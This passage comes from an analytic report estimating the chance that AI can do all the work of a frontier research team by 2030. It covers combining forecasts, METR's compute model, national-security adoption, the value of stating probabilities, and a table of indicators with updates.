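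However, changing the weights makes only a modest difference. Using the superforecasters' averages (45.0, 42.4 and 12.6 percent) as weights gives 46 percent, and equal weights give 58 percent. This fits earlier findings on combining forecasts. *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of more than 50 years of research, reports that simple averages often beat sophisticated weighting. *Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2023) adds that two sets of weights must be surprisingly different to produce meaningfully different forecasts.

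The chance on the middle path affects the total more. If that chance is 35 percent instead of 65 percent, the total falls to 36 percent, and if it is 90 percent, the total rises to 62 percent. Published models support both values, since Lifland and colleagues' steady-pace projection gives 2027 and METR's model gives 2032.

METR's model shows why the middle path is so uncertain. It assumes that the share of research tasks AI can do rises along an S-curve as effective compute grows. Going from 50 to 73 percent takes between about 4.5 and 67 times as much effective compute, depending on a parameter that nobody has measured well. Going from 50 to 99 percent requires repeating that multiplication 4.6 times. In the model, effective compute grows 13-fold a year at first. If AI could do half the tasks in January 2026 and that growth rate held, it would reach 99 percent between September 2028 and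 the middle of 2033. The 2030 deadline falls well inside that range. The model also never reaches 100 percent, so even a correct date from it would not account for the last 1 percent of the work.

One approach gives 38 percent, with a range of 15 to 56, and the other gives 50 percent, with a range of 36 to 62. The same analyst judged the same evidence both times, so their rough agreement is not independent confirmation. The mixture's slow path already includes shortages and a deliberate slowdown, so lowering the estimate again for such limits would count them twice. A fair combined estimate is about 45 percent, with a range of 15 to 60.

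Forecasters who build models usually leave extra room for error. In August, Brendan Halstead of the AI Futures Project got a 70 percent chance of automated coding by January 2030 from the group's model, and nearly 90 percent by 2035. Halstead thought this was too confident and lowered the figures to 60 and 80 percent. Lifland had changed an earlier model's date from December 2028 to 2030 to allow for unknown mistakes, and thought in August that 2030 looked more accurate.

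### From capability to use and effect

The earlier the capability arrives, the longer a military or intelligence service has to adopt it. Suppose the 45 percent chance of arrival splits into 25 points before the end of 2028 and 20 points after. If a service has a 50 percent chance of using the AI in regular work by the end of 2030 after an early arrival, and a 15 percent chance after a late one, the overall chance of use is 0.25 × 0.5 + 0.20 × 0.15, or about 16 percent. If such use has a 25 percent chance of changing a security outcome before the deadline, the overall chance of a changed outcome is about 4 percent.

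With weaker systems and accidents included, the chance that *some* AI changes a security outcome by 2030 is much higher.

Estimates of AI's effects deserve the least trust. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues found that economic forecasts differed mainly because people disagreed about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, not how soon it would come. Economists gave a 61 percent chance of moderate or rapid progress by 2030 but still expected GDP to grow 2.5 percent a year, citing the slow spread of electricity and computers. METR (2025) found the same disagreement in a pilot survey that asked eight experts on AI forecasting and ten superforecasters for the chances of extreme events, such as world energy use doubling or halving within a year. The experts' median was above 18 percent for every event, and the superforecasters' was below 0.5 percent. Asking both groups to assume that AI progress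 had tripled in speed did not close the gap.

Adoption in national security could differ from adoption in the wider economy. The Government Office for Science expects commercial and national security pressures to drive fast adoption in most of its scenarios, though it sees barriers in all of them. An analyst who knows a particular service's procurement rules and classified networks can probably improve the 50 and 15 percent estimates used here more easily than the 45 percent estimate.

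### Is it better not to give a number?

The Government Office for Science deliberately gave no likelihoods. It describes AI as a case of deep uncertainty, in which even the range of possible outcomes is unknown, and says that calculating probabilities cannot resolve this. It intends officials to test each policy against every scenario to see where it fails. The calculations above give this position some support, since three sets of guesses, none of them absurd, turned one base rate into 19, 50 and 74 percent. A minister may also remember "45 percent" without remembering how it was calculated.

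The AI Futures Project makes the opposite case in its *AI Futures Model*. It acknowledges that its forecasting relies partly on intuition, but argues that people find it hard to combine so many considerations without a quantitative framework, and that building one shows which arguments matter most. A government that can't afford to prepare fully for every scenario also has to judge how likely each one is in order to decide how much to spend on it, even if nobody writes that judgment down. Even the Government Office for Science says that AI systems in 2030 "will likely" operate more autonomously.

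Scenarios are better than probabilities for finding weaknesses in a plan. But a rough probability, stated along with its inputs, is better than an unstated one for deciding how much to spend on fixing those weaknesses. The evidence isn't precise enough to support a decision that would change if the estimate moved from 40 to 50 percent.

### Reporting the estimate

A written judgment could say that there is about a 45 percent chance, with a defensible range of 15 to 60 percent, that AI able to do all the work of a frontier research team will exist by the end of 2030. In ODNI's vocabulary, 45 percent is on the line between "unlikely" and "roughly even chance", so the number is more informative than either phrase. The judgment should also name the assumption that affects it most, which is how far success on checkable tasks carries over to the rest of a researcher's job. The weak and strong readings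 differ on this assumption, and METR's model is most sensitive to a similar setting and to how quickly new ideas get harder to find.

The analyst should choose and write down the reference class before doing the update, and not change it afterward, because someone who dislikes the answer can always find another class. For example, applying a likelihood ratio of 18 to the 80 percent success rate of old computing forecasts would give 99 percent, but it would count trends twice.

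Finally, the report should list dated indicators and specify in advance how each would change the estimate. Each update in this table starts from 45 percent.

| Indicator | Chance if automation comes by 2030 | Chance if it doesn't | Estimate if seen | Estimate if not seen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR measures a one-month time horizon by the end of July 2027 | 90% | 80% | 48% | 29% |
| METR rates models clearly above the bar at designing evaluations by the end of 2027 | 60% | 25% | 66% | 30% |
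| Outside evaluators find that AI has tripled the pace of progress at a leading company by the end of 2027 | 50% | 15% | 73% | 32% |
| Anthropic's progress falls back to its pace before October 2025 for most of 2027 | 15% | 45% | 21% | 56% |
| The largest planned data centers open no more than three months late, by April 2028 | 70% | 60% | 49% | 38% |

When everyone expects an indicator to appear, it is informative mainly if it doesn't. METR's pilot survey found this with RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks that take about a day. Forecasters said AI beating people on it would tell them little, because many already expected it by 2027. A harder test, in which AI beats human researchers at open-ended, month-long projects, raised the superforecasters' median chance of a threefold acceleration by 2029 from 8 to 18 percent, a likelihood ratio of about 2.5. The experts' estimate barely moved,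 from 20 to 20.5 percent.

Company announcements need similar care. Anthropic told investors in November that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration from AI, according to Cotra, who thinks it already has. A later announcement that it had crossed the threshold would therefore add little new information.

Indicators can also stop working. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says that its trial of how much AI speeds up programmers has become unreliable. Some programmers refused to take part or held back tasks they expected AI to speed up, and many now run several AI agents at once, which makes it hard to time a single task. Even working indicators can be summarized in more than one way. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) put progress at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace when they averaged by category, but at 75 percent when they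 averaged the individual predictions. The analyst should choose how to summarize the indicators before the results come in. The updates in the table shouldn't be multiplied together, because a faster pace at Anthropic would make several of the indicators more likely at once.
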